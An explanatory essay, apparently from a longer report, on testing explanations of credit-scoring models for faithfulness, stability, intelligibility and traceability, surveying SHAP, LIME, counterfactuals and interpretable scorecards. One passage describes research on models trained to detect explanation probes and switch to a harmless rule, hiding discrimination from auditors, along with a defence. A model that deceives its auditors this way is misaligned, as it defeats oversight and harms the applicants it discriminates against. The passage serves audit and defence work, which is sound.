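Much of this work starts from a few legal phrases. The Court of Justice of the European Union requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", so a lender can test whether its explanation is faithful to that procedure. The explanation must also be "intelligible", which the lender can test by questioning people who receive it. Article 12 of the AI Act is meant to ensure traceability, which can be tested by picking a past decision and trying to reconstruct it from the records.

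### A definition of faithfulness

The Vienna court in CK's case feared that the right to an explanation would be useless if companies could give incorrect information and nobody could check it. A faithfulness test is one way to check, by comparing the results an explanation implies for altered cases with the model's actual outputs.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) formally defines when an attribution is faithful. The paper comes from Guide Labs, which trains language models designed to be interpretable. An attribution divides an output among inputs, concepts or training examples and gives each a number. It is faithful, for a stated set of changes and a stated tolerance, if its numbers predict the effects of those changes within the tolerance and if training prepared the model for the altered cases. Without a stated set of changes and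 a stated tolerance, the claim that an explanation is faithful can't be tested.

Guide Labs then lists five conditions for an inherently interpretable model, meaning one whose training makes such explanations reliable:

- Nativeness: the factors in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output. "Careless spending" fails if an analyst inferred it from the application and the credit model never used it.
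- Agreement: |observed change − predicted change| ≤ tolerance. The predicted change comes from the explanation alone, before anyone runs the model on the altered case.
- Validity: the altered cases are of a kind that the model met in training.
- Interpretation: the human description of each factor is accurate. A factor labelled "payment history" fails if it also carries information about the applicant's neighbourhood.
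- Coverage: the named factors account for at least a set share of the output, and the explanation reports the remainder. If the threshold is 90%, an explanation that accounts for 60% of a score fails, even if that part is correct.

A model can meet the first three conditions and still fail on interpretation. In Guide Labs' example, a factor labelled "sports" also contains hidden information about gender. The attribution correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the factor, but the label is incomplete. Rerunning the model will not expose this, so people have to compare the label with what the factor responds to.

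The company built a language model, Steerling-8B, to meet all five conditions, and it has an interest in a definition that favours explanations built in during training. Agreement and validity still help test post-hoc explanations. For a credit model with a few dozen named inputs, nativeness and interpretation are fairly easy to satisfy, because the inputs are the factors.

### An acceptance test for the refused loan

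An acceptance test is one that a system must pass before anyone relies on it. Suppose the borrower's score was 20 points below the pass mark, and the lender allows a difference of up to 5 points between the predicted and actual change in score. According to the explanation, clearing the two missed payments would add 30 points. The tester changes only the payment record and runs the same model version again. The score rises by 8 points, 22 fewer than predicted, so the explanation fails. The table adds two more changes, also with invented figures.

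| Change to the application | Predicted change | Observed change | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments: from two to none | +30 | +8 | 22 | Fail |
| Debt share: from 46% to 37% | +24 | +21 | 3 | Pass |
| Credit history: from 14 to 36 months | +9 | +12 | 3 | Pass |

The explanation would lead the borrower to expect approval once the creditor corrected its false report, but she would still be 12 points short. Reducing her debt share would have been the better plan.

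Testing one explanation gives little evidence about the method that produced it, so the lender would repeat the test on, say, 200 past refusals and reject the method if more than 10 explanations failed. A scorecard that adds points would pass even if the test allowed no difference between the predicted and observed changes, because both come from the same sum.

The comparison works only if the altered application resembles those in the training data. Suppose the tester tries to remove the effect of credit history by setting it to zero months, but leaves the two missed payments in place. No such applicant exists, since a person who has never had credit cannot have missed a payment on it. The model will still return a score, but its training data included no cases like this. A large difference might mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that the model behaves oddly on impossible applicants,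 and a small difference would be just as hard to interpret.

Testers can avoid most unrealistic altered applications by using changes that occur among real applicants and by updating related fields together. If they set the number of missed payments to zero, for instance, they also have to change "months since last missed payment". They can also measure how far each altered application lies from its nearest neighbours in the training data, and discard it if it lies farther away than 99% of real applications do.

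### Stability

Explanations should be stable, meaning that similar cases receive similar reasons. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) interprets all the explanation duties it examines in the Act as requiring stability. A lender could take 100 pairs of applicants who differ only trivially and have nearly the same score, and require the two main reasons to match in at least 95 pairs. The scores need to be close because a model may give two similar people very different scores, and faithful explanations should then differ too.

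Some explanation methods use random sampling, so they can give different reasons for the same case on each run. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) therefore measures stability as the average similarity of explanations over repeated runs. It warns that when explanations vary, someone could pick the one that suits their interests. For example, a lender could run the method ten times and send the applicant the most innocuous result.

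Counterfactual explanations need a further check. A borrower who learns that a debt share of 37% would have led to approval will assume that 30% would too. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) uses a loan example to show that such assumptions can be wrong for complex models. The tester can run the model at 35%, 30% and 25% and fail the explanation if any of these leads to a refusal.

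### Intelligibility

UK medicines regulation already has a pass mark for whether people can understand written information. Drug companies are legally required to consult patients about the leaflets that come with medicines, and MHRA's *Best practice guidance on patient information leaflets* describes how the regulator judges the results. The company first decides which messages matter most for safe use. It then recruits people who might rely on the leaflet, excluding health professionals, and asks them open questions that don't hint at the answer. The target is for 90% of literate adults to find the information and 90% of those to understand it. That is 81% overall, and in practice the regulator expects 16 of 20 participants to succeed. Each question must pass separately, so good results on dosage can't make up for a warning that too few people understood.

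A lender could test refusal letters the same way, using readers who don't work in banking. It might ask them which facts counted against the applicant, what the applicant should do if one of those facts is wrong, and what would have led to approval. The second question tests whether the applicant could contest the decision. The lender should mark the answers instead of asking readers whether they found the letter clear. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study with 316 participants, measured accuracy and perceived ease of understanding separately.

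Twenty readers are enough to find bad wording but not to certify a letter. A letter that only 70% of applicants would understand still has about a 24% chance of getting 16 or more correct answers and passing. A lender that sends thousands of refusals can afford a larger sample.

Testing is also necessary because researchers disagree about which kind of explanation people understand. The Court suggested that a counterfactual might be enough, but participants in a loan study, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), reported understanding counterfactuals less well than explanations that listed the influential features. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) did not confirm earlier findings that counterfactuals help. These results don't rule out counterfactuals, but a lender cannot assume that people will understand a letter just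 because it uses a format the Court mentioned.

### Traceability

To test traceability, a tester gives the records of a past refusal to someone who did not work on the case. That person has to reconstruct the decision, from the inputs to what the staff did with the result, and reproduce the score.

An auditor may be unable to replay an AI system's decision even when all the files have been stored. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this on 44 records of AI agents developing financial trading strategies. The auditor was a language model with a fixed number of lookups. When the files were linked to each other and ordered by workflow stage, it found all the requested evidence and replayed all 44 decisions. It found 43.2% of the evidence when the same files were not in that order, and 27.6% when it had only the final files. It replayed no decisions in either case. A human auditor with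 more time might do better with disordered files, but would face the same problem if intermediate files were missing.

A reconstruction can fail for several reasons, so it helps to test five properties of the records separately. The thresholds below are examples for the loan case.

| Property | Test | Example threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Count the required items that the record contains and links to this decision | All items, in every sampled case |
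| Integrity | Alter copies of stored entries and run the lender's checks on them | The checks detect all 100 alterations |
| Granularity | Trace each stated reason back to its source | Every reason leads to a named creditor or document |
| Reproducibility | Run the recorded model version on the recorded inputs | Same decision, with a score within 1 point |
| Retention | Reconstruct decisions from the oldest month that the lender must still hold | All sampled cases, up to 25 months after notification |

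Testing whether a record is complete requires a list of what it should contain. *Record Sufficiency* notes that earlier work on reviewable decisions left the format of records to future guidance, and proposes content that a checker can enumerate. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) turns such a list into a score from 0 to 1, the share of required items that the record contains and ties to the decision. If a lender requires ten items and the log has nine, but one of the nine is a credit report that nobody can match to the application, the score is 0.8. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) adds that a record is adequate only if a reader can reconstruct the decision's context, such as the thresholds that applied that day.

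Granularity is the level of detail at which someone can trace the data. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) tests whether a documented chain links every factor in a robot's decision to a particular sensor reading, and gives partial credit if some links are missing. In the loan case, the income figure might be traceable to a payslip, but the missed payments only to the credit agency. The borrower then couldn't identify the creditor whose mistake harmed her.

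Explanations need records too. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an auditor must be able to establish which model, data and configuration produced an explanation. Otherwise nobody can repeat the faithfulness test on the explanation the borrower received.

The 25-month threshold in the table comes from Regulation B. The AI Act's minimum for keeping logs is only six months, so a lender in the EU should base its threshold on how long people have to bring a claim, as far as data protection law allows.

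### Setting the thresholds

The tolerance for error should shrink near the cut-off. A tolerance of 5 points is reasonable for a borrower who missed the cut-off by 20, but if the borrower missed it by 3, an error of that size could make the explanation predict approval when the borrower would still be refused. The share of explanations that may fail should depend on the harm a failure could cause. A phone company might accept a 5% failure rate for €10 contracts, while a hospital that uses explanations to check treatment recommendations should accept a far lower rate and investigate each failure that could have changed a treatment.

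The properties an explanation needs depend on its audience. In Sovrano and colleagues' reading of the AI Act, an explanation for an affected person under Article 86 must be short and need not cover the model's full rationale. Staff who oversee the system need reasonably complete information, which need not be short. Technical documentation for authorities must be complete and detailed. All three audiences need faithful and stable explanations. One of the researchers is a legal expert, but no court has confirmed this reading. The researchers also warn that their scores for individual methods do not prove compliance.

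Their requirements for Article 86 conflict. The explanation must be short, yet it may leave out only factors that are irrelevant to the output. If a model has 50 inputs and each has some influence, no explanation can meet both requirements. A coverage threshold would be a compromise. For example, the lender could list the fewest factors that account for 80% of the borrower's shortfall and state that the others had a smaller effect.

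The lender should set the thresholds before the test, as the MHRA expects drug companies to do. Otherwise the lender could raise the tolerance from 5 points to 25 after seeing the result for the missed payments.

### Criticism of faithfulness metrics

Researchers have proposed many ways to measure faithfulness, and these can give contradictory results. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. A developer could therefore make an explanation method look better by choosing a metric that favors it.

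Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two of the three metrics, can give different results for the same explanation. Suppose a model rejects everyone who has missed payments or a debt share above 40%. A borrower has both, and the explanation names only the missed payments. A sufficiency test keeps the missed payments and gives the rest of the application typical values. The model still rejects the borrower, so the explanation passes. A comprehensiveness test removes the missed payments and keeps everything else. The model again rejects the borrower, because of the debt share, so the explanation fails.

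Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because the metrics test different claims. They are replying to some critics who concluded that certain metrics are too unreliable for real use. The sufficiency test shows that the missed payments were enough for a refusal, but it would be false to tell the borrower that she would have got the loan without them. The tester should decide what the explanation claims and what the recipient will use it for, and then choose the metric. This answer is convincing, although it leaves the developer with a choice that an auditor has to examine.

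That choice can be hard even when the purpose is clear. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for selecting the reasons in refusal notices. It compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant and divides the difference in their risk scores among the factors. Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The method assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting either of the first two would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the credit file overstated how much credit the applicant used, the notice would give the applicant no reason to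 check that figure.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would work in this case but fail in the earlier one, where either fact was enough for a refusal, so neither would count as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues offer no general rule for such interactions, but they do think the reference applicant should be close to the pass mark, because the notice is meant to show where the application fell short. They also note that a 2026 rule amending Regulation B left the duty to give reasons in place.

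Other critics object to how testers alter the inputs. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, point out that scores for explanations of medical images depend on what replaces the removed pixels, the size of the removed regions and the order of removal. The altered images may also be unlike any in the training data. Akter et al. treat the metrics only as complementary evidence. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, reports similar problems and describes one response, filling the gaps with realistic content. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects the scores for how much information each alteration removes. These problems are less serious for loan applications, where "no missed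 payments" is an ordinary value, than for scans, where there is no obvious way to represent missing tissue.

A test can also be too easy. Some attribution methods guarantee by design that the factors' contributions add up to the difference between two scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that such methods trivially pass any test that checks only the total. The 30 points attributed to missed payments could be off by 22 even when the total is correct.

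### Unjust rules and bad decisions

An explanation can pass all these tests and still describe an unjust rule. If a model deducts 40 points for living in a poor district, a faithful explanation will list the district, and the borrower may understand it perfectly. Sovrano and colleagues accept this, and count an explanation as faithful if it correctly shows a model's bias. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses a credit-scoring example to argue that the law should demand justifiable AI instead of explainable AI. Whether a lender may use someone's district is a question for discrimination law and public debate, and a faithfulness score can't settle it. The explanation is still useful, because without it the borrower might never learn that the district counted.

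A log can pass its tests even if nobody properly reviewed the decisions it records. Suppose an employee confirmed 40 refusals in ten minutes without opening a single file. The log could still contain every required item, pass the integrity check and reproduce each score exactly. It would also include the time of each confirmation, but a supervisor or a court would have to decide whether an average of 15 seconds was long enough for a proper review.

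## Explaining a model after it is trained

Analysts mostly explain trained models by using attribution methods (Shapley values, local surrogate models and gradients) or searching for counterfactuals. Each method requires them to make choices that can change the explanation.

### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide joint winnings among a group of players. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, applies his rule to models by treating the inputs as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

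In an invented example, a model scores borrowers on two inputs, debt share and missed payments, and gives a typical applicant 600. Replacing only that applicant's debt share with the refused borrower's lowers the score to 590. Replacing only the missed payments lowers it to 580, and replacing both lowers it to 540. The two changes lower the score by 60 points together, but their separate effects add up to only 30, so there is no obvious way to divide the loss between them. Shapley's rule averages each input's effect over every possible order of making the changes. Debt share lowers the score by 10 points if it is changed first and by 40 if it is changed after missed payments, an average of 25. Missed payments lower it by 20 or 50, an average of 35, and the two averages add up to the full 60 points.

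For any number of inputs, the contribution of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second bracket is the effect of adding input i to S. With two inputs, each weight is one half.

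Shapley proved that his rule for dividing a total among inputs is the only one with all four properties listed in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The contributions add up to the total, interchangeable inputs get equal contributions, an input that never changes the output gets zero, and the contributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the contributions for each model.

This uniqueness depends on a definition of v, which the analyst has to supply because most models cannot run with an input missing. Analysts often fill the gap with values from other applicants, but this can create impossible people, such as someone who pays €1,104 a month on debt from an income of €900. They can instead draw values only from applicants who resemble the borrower on the known inputs. However, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) notes, citing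 earlier work, that this method can give a large contribution to an input that the model ignores. Regulation B would not allow a lender to give such an input as a reason.

Exact calculation is slow because the number of groups of inputs doubles with each added input and passes a million at 20 inputs. KernelSHAP estimates the contributions from a sample of groups. TreeSHAP computes them exactly and quickly for models made of decision trees, which are common in lending.

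Even an exact Shapley value does not predict what happens when one fact changes. If the creditors withdrew the missed payments in the example, the score would rise by 50 points, from 540 to 590, but the attribution was 35. With a tolerance of 5 points, this explanation would fail the acceptance test for the refused loan.

### How the baseline changes the top reason

The choice of baseline can change the top reason in an attribution, just as it can in the comparisons that Regulation B's commentary suggests. This happens even in a linear model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) shows that the SHAP value of an input in such a model is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

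Suppose a linear model deducts 1 point for each percentage point of debt share and 15 points for each missed payment. The borrower has a debt share of 46% and two missed payments.

| Fact | Borrower | Average of all applicants | Deduction | Average of approved applicants | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt share | 46% | 40% | 6 | 20% | 26 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | 22.5 | 0.4 | 24 |

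The borrower lost the most points for missed payments when compared with all applicants, and for her debt share when compared with approved applicants. Both answers are correct, but if her letter gave only one reason, she would check either her bank records or her budget, and only checking the bank records would reveal a false entry.

The lender should therefore choose the baseline before it sees the results and name it in the letter. Shanklin and colleagues suggest using a reference applicant close to the pass mark, which would suit a refusal notice.

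### Local surrogates and gradients

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates a complex model with a simple one that only needs to be accurate for applications similar to a single applicant's. The analyst makes, say, 1,000 copies of the application with slightly different values and runs the complex model on each. The analyst then fits a linear formula to the scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

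In *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, Damen, Wiersma and colleagues used LIME to explain a model that predicts loan defaults. For one application, the model predicted an 82% probability of default, which LIME attributed mainly to a low checking-account balance and the applicant's youth. The model was right about only 74% of the test loans. A LIME chart doesn't show whether the prediction it explains is correct, so staff also need to know the model's error rate.

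LIME's explanation depends on how much the altered copies of a borrower's application may differ from the original. Suppose a model deducts 30 points from anyone with a debt share above 40% and otherwise ignores debt. If the copies have debt shares between 44% and 48%, they all lose the same 30 points, and the formula LIME fits to the scores gives debt share no weight. If the debt shares range from 30% to 60%, debt share becomes a leading reason. The borrower would want to know about the 40% limit, but only the wider range reveals its effect.

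Gradient methods use the slope of a model's output, which is how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. They suit neural networks but not models made of decision trees, whose scores move in steps and so have no useful slope. For an image, these methods compute a slope for every pixel and show the results as a saliency map, which might highlight the part of a scan that influenced a diagnosis.

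A slope describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it can miss the effect of larger ones. Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, averages each input's slope along a straight path from a baseline to the actual values, then multiplies that average by the input's total change. The resulting contributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the two ends of the path, but they again depend on the choice of baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Each input gets half the credit if both baselines are 0, but the second gets all of it if its baseline is 0 and the first input's is 1.

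### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to an application that would change the model's decision. Analysts usually exclude facts that nobody can change, such as age, and have to define "smallest".

Suppose the linear model above left the borrower 20 points short. She would get the loan if her debt share fell from 46% to 26%, or if both missed payments disappeared. She would also get it if one missed payment disappeared and her debt share fell to 41%. A search that minimises the number of changed facts would never return this last option. But if one missed payment was a creditor's mistake, this option is the easiest for her, since she needs only a correction and a €120 cut in her monthly debt payments. A lender could show several counterfactuals and let her choose.

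Programs that search for counterfactuals usually take shortcuts, and *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) points out that the ones they find may not be the nearest. Such a counterfactual is still true, but it may require the borrower to change more than necessary.

### Random and deceptive models

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some saliency maps hardly depend on what the model has learned. The researchers replaced the learned parameters of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that explained the model should have changed drastically. Maps from plain gradients did change, but those from guided backpropagation, a method popular for its sharp pictures, barely changed when the upper layers were random. They looked convincing because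 they traced the outlines of objects, as a simple edge detector does.

This result was evidence against particular methods, and researchers have since improved gradients by changing the model. Günther and colleagues cite several studies in which people could often interpret the gradients of networks trained to withstand small changes in the input, while the gradients of ordinary networks were noisy.

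Developers can also build a model to fool the methods used to explain it. LIME and KernelSHAP run the model on altered copies of a case, many of which look unlike any real one. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) trained a detector to recognise these copies. Their classifiers discriminated on real cases, for example by race or gender, but switched to a harmless rule whenever the detector found a copy. They tested this on data covering 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. LIME typically ranked the harmless feature first, although the real decisions depended on the sensitive one, while SHAP was somewhat harder to fool.

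Later research has confirmed this weakness. Günther and colleagues list further manipulation studies up to 2026, and a 2024 result that auditing such explanations afterwards is hard. An auditor with access to the model can partly defend against manipulation by taking real applications, changing only the applicant's gender and comparing the decisions. The altered applications look realistic, so a detector that picks out unrealistic inputs should not flag them.

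Madsen and colleagues address the related problem of models that behave oddly on unfamiliar inputs, though no one intended them to deceive. They trained their language model on texts with parts masked out, so that inputs with missing information would be familiar to it. This training makes removal tests more meaningful, but it would not stop a dishonest developer.

### Disagreement and impossibility results

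Explanation methods also contradict each other when nobody is manipulating them. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six methods on four datasets. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Krishna, Han and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they often encountered such disagreements.

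*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that many of these conflicts are not errors, because methods with different baselines or neighbourhoods measure different things. For the 40% debt limit, the narrow and wide versions of LIME were both accurate within their own range. This doesn't help a borrower who receives one explanation without being told what it measures.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more serious limitation of SHAP and integrated gradients. Both methods are complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline's. Both are also linear, which here means that if inputs do not interact, each one's contribution depends on that input alone. If the model could be any that an ordinary neural network can represent, someone who uses such an attribution to predict whether raising an input would raise or lower the score is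 not guaranteed to do better than guessing, because for any attribution and any specified behavior near the applicant, some model has both.

The problem comes from comparing the applicant with a distant baseline. Suppose a credit score rises with the number of accounts up to four and then falls slightly. An applicant with five accounts gets a positive contribution for accounts when compared with someone who has one, but opening a sixth would lower the score.

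This proof concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ten trained networks on each of eight datasets. Five datasets were tables, including one of credit applications, and three were images. They shifted one input by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution predicted the effect on the output. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted it about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. The result does not apply to linear models, for which all these methods give the right answer.

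The proposed remedy is to query the model directly. In one example with ten inputs and a model whose output cannot change abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a relevant sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Most credit models could complete that many runs quickly.

Günther and colleagues (updated November 2026) reach a similar conclusion for more methods. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other cases more than the prediction alone does. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative for smooth functions of unlimited complexity. If a model can be arbitrarily complex, knowing that a debt share of 37% would lead to approval doesn't help us determine whether 36% would too.

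The same explanations become informative once the recipient knows that the model is simple enough. Suppose the lender guarantees that the borrower would clear the pass mark by 10 points at a debt share of 37%, and that the score never changes by more than 2 points per percentage point of debt share. She can then be sure of approval at any debt share between 32% and 42%, if nothing else changes. The 2026 result therefore suggests a partial fix, which is for the lender to limit how sharply its model reacts and publish that limit with the explanation. However, a model with tight enough limits may be simple enough for people to read directly.

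### Different reasons from equally accurate models

Many different models can usually fit the same past loans about equally well. Researchers call them the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. Suppose salary and bonus rise and fall together among past borrowers. One model may predict defaults mainly from salary and another mainly from bonus, with the same accuracy. An applicant refused by both would get a different main reason from each, and each explanation could be faithful to its model.

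Thackshanaramana measured how often explanations disagree between models that make the same prediction, using 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons. In 35.4% of comparisons, the rank correlation between the models' SHAP explanations was below 0.5. The disagreement was greatest between different types of model, such as tree-based and linear ones. For example, a tree-based model can learn that debt matters more for people with missed payments, while a linear model can't represent this interaction and spreads its effect over several inputs. Thackshanaramana argues that more data would not remove this disagreement, so a lender's choice of model type also influences the reasons its customers will receive.

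Models of the same type can disagree too. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when inputs are correlated in this way, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across retrained models and complete in the sense of leaving no ties. The proof is short. Suppose one model gives salary more weight and an equally good one gives bonus more. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say salary. A stable ranking keeps that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model that gives bonus more weight. A computer has checked the proof. (The paper misdescribes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP has both.)

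Caraker and colleagues also simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models that differed only because of randomness in training. Of the 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2% would have received a different top reason from at least one of the models. On real data from Lending Club, an American online lender, they found no unstable pairs among the correlated inputs. Age and length of credit history were closely correlated, but age mattered about three times as much, so retraining did not reverse their order of importance. Instability requires inputs that are both correlated and similarly important. A lender can check for it by retraining its own model several times.

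The researchers propose averaging the attributions over 25 or more models. In the simulation, this made every top reason stable, with ties between kinds of income for 12.3% of applicants. The average is useful for studying what predicts default in general, but it is a poor basis for a refusal letter because the letter might name salary when the model used for the decision gave more weight to bonus.

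Reporting correlated inputs together is a better solution for individual letters. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions if the inputs are correlated, and that attribution to groups can succeed. "Your income, including salary and bonus" is a stable reason that still describes the model in use. But grouping can hide an error in one input. If the lender merged missed payments into "your credit record", the borrower might never learn of the false entry.

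An auditor who applies an exact SHAP method with a fixed baseline to the model version that made the decisions will get the same feature ranking every time. Caraker and colleagues therefore go too far when they compare a SHAP-based discrimination audit of a single model to a coin toss, because the variation they describe is between retrained versions. The lender has to keep the version it used, since a retrained one may produce different reasons.

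A statement of reasons can thus be accurate about the model without identifying what makes the borrower a risk. Sometimes equally accurate models also reach different decisions, and one refuses a loan that another would approve. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) links such cases to what earlier researchers called a "crisis of justifiability". *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that equally good models have an equal claim to be right, so their disagreement gives the applicant grounds to contest the decision. None of the laws discussed above entitles a borrower to another model's decision, but the lender could run a few alternatives and have an employee review every application on which they disagree.

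### Where post-hoc explanations suffice

Despite these results, post-hoc methods can help people find faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow. They showed its predictions to 27 students who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted the model, and 12 suspected that it was using the snow. After seeing LIME's explanations, only three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations did not have to be exact, because the students only needed a suspicion that someone could then test.

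*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) found that attributions could reveal a misleading image background but could not reliably reveal mislabeled training images. Participants in the study mostly judged models by their predictions and failed to use the attributions to spot defective models.

Engineers can also judge an explanation by whether it leads to a better design. In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) describe work that used SHAP to find the most important structures in a turbulent flow and then trained a control system to act on them, with very good results. They also warn that an attribution can create a false sense of understanding. Engineers can use measurements to correct a misleading attribution, but a person refused a loan usually has no such check. Günther and colleagues likewise see uninformative explanations as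 a bigger problem in legal settings than in debugging.

Post-hoc methods also work on models already in use. A lender that buys scores from a vendor may be unable to replace the model or see inside it, but LIME, KernelSHAP and counterfactual search need only inputs and outputs. The Court of Justice has suggested that a counterfactual might be a sufficient explanation, and counterfactuals are the easiest kind to check because they can be verified by rerunning the model.

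Whether a post-hoc explanation satisfies a duty depends on what the duty requires and what else the lender does.

| Task | Suitable post-hoc explanation | What the lender must add |
|---|---|---|
| Explain an automated decision under the GDPR | Counterfactual, with the main factors in plain words | Reruns at the stated value and beyond it |
| Give principal reasons under Regulation B | Attribution | A baseline fixed in advance, and reruns with the stated facts changed singly and together |
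| Explain the main elements of a decision under Article 86 | Attribution or counterfactual | The same reruns, and an account of the system's role |
| Help staff oversee a system under Article 14 | Either, as a prompt for questions | The model's error rate, and authority to overrule it |
| Check for discrimination | None is sufficient | Outcome statistics, and real applications rerun with the sensitive fact changed |
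| Find out whether an input was false | None | Provenance records |

Post-hoc explanations are least adequate for models with many strong interactions between inputs. For these models, every short list of reasons may fail the tests, whichever explanation method the lender tries. An American lender would still have to give applicants specific reasons, so it would need to simplify the model or stop using it for credit decisions.

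## Decision models that can be read directly

A lender that cannot explain its model well enough can replace it with one that people can read. For data in tables, such as loan applications, the main choices are scorecards, rule lists and additive models. For images and text, developers can build a concept bottleneck model, which translates the input into named concepts before making a decision.

### Scorecards

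Suppose the lender uses a scorecard that starts everyone at 560 points, and approves loans for scores of 530 or more. The refused borrower loses 25 points for her debt share, 40 for her missed payments and 10 for her short credit history, and gains 15 for her income. Her total is 500, which is 30 points short of approval.

The lender can rank the reasons by comparing her points with the most that anyone can get for each fact.

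| Fact | Borrower's points | Best attainable | Points lost | Total if she had the best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −40 | +5 | 45 | 545, approved |
| Debt share | −25 | +10 | 35 | 535, approved |
| Credit history | −10 | +15 | 25 | 525, refused |
| Income | +15 | +25 | 10 | 510, refused |

Correcting either the missed payments or the debt share would be enough on its own. Neither a longer credit history nor a higher income would be enough alone, but together they would bring her to 535.

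If the lender publishes the card, she can also use it to answer questions that a refusal letter leaves out. Suppose only one of the two missed payments was recorded in error, and the card deducts 15 points for a single missed payment. Correcting the error would raise her score to 525, so she would also have to reduce her debt a little to be approved. She can work this out exactly without running the lender's software.

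An American lender that ranks reasons this way would have to check that its reasons are substantially similar to those produced by the methods in Regulation B's commentary, which compare applicants with averages.

To make a scorecard, analysts usually divide each input into ranges and fit a weighted sum to past loans. They then rescale the weights and round them to whole points. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, warns that rounding tends to make the model less accurate. RiskSLIM, an algorithm she describes, searches directly for a short list of whole-number points. It produced a five-line card that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. Each of three facts about earlier arrests adds a point, as does being 18 to 24 years old, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A total of −1 means a risk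 of 11.9%, and a total of 4 means 95.3%.

### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the first rule that matches a case decides it. The CORELS algorithm, which Rudin also describes, looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical results to exclude most of them. On data about defendants in Broward County, Florida, it found the best list in under a minute.

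That list predicts another arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. According to Rudin, it is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use and that takes more than 130 factors.

A rule list gives a very short reason for a decision, but a borrower may need to read the later rules too. Suppose the lender's first rule is to refuse anyone with two missed payments, and its second is to refuse anyone with a debt share above 40% and less than two years of credit history. The borrower fits both rules, but the first decides her case and is the true and complete reason for her refusal. If her creditors withdrew the missed payments, the lender would still refuse her under the second rule.

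### Additive models

In an additive model, each input makes its own contribution to the score:

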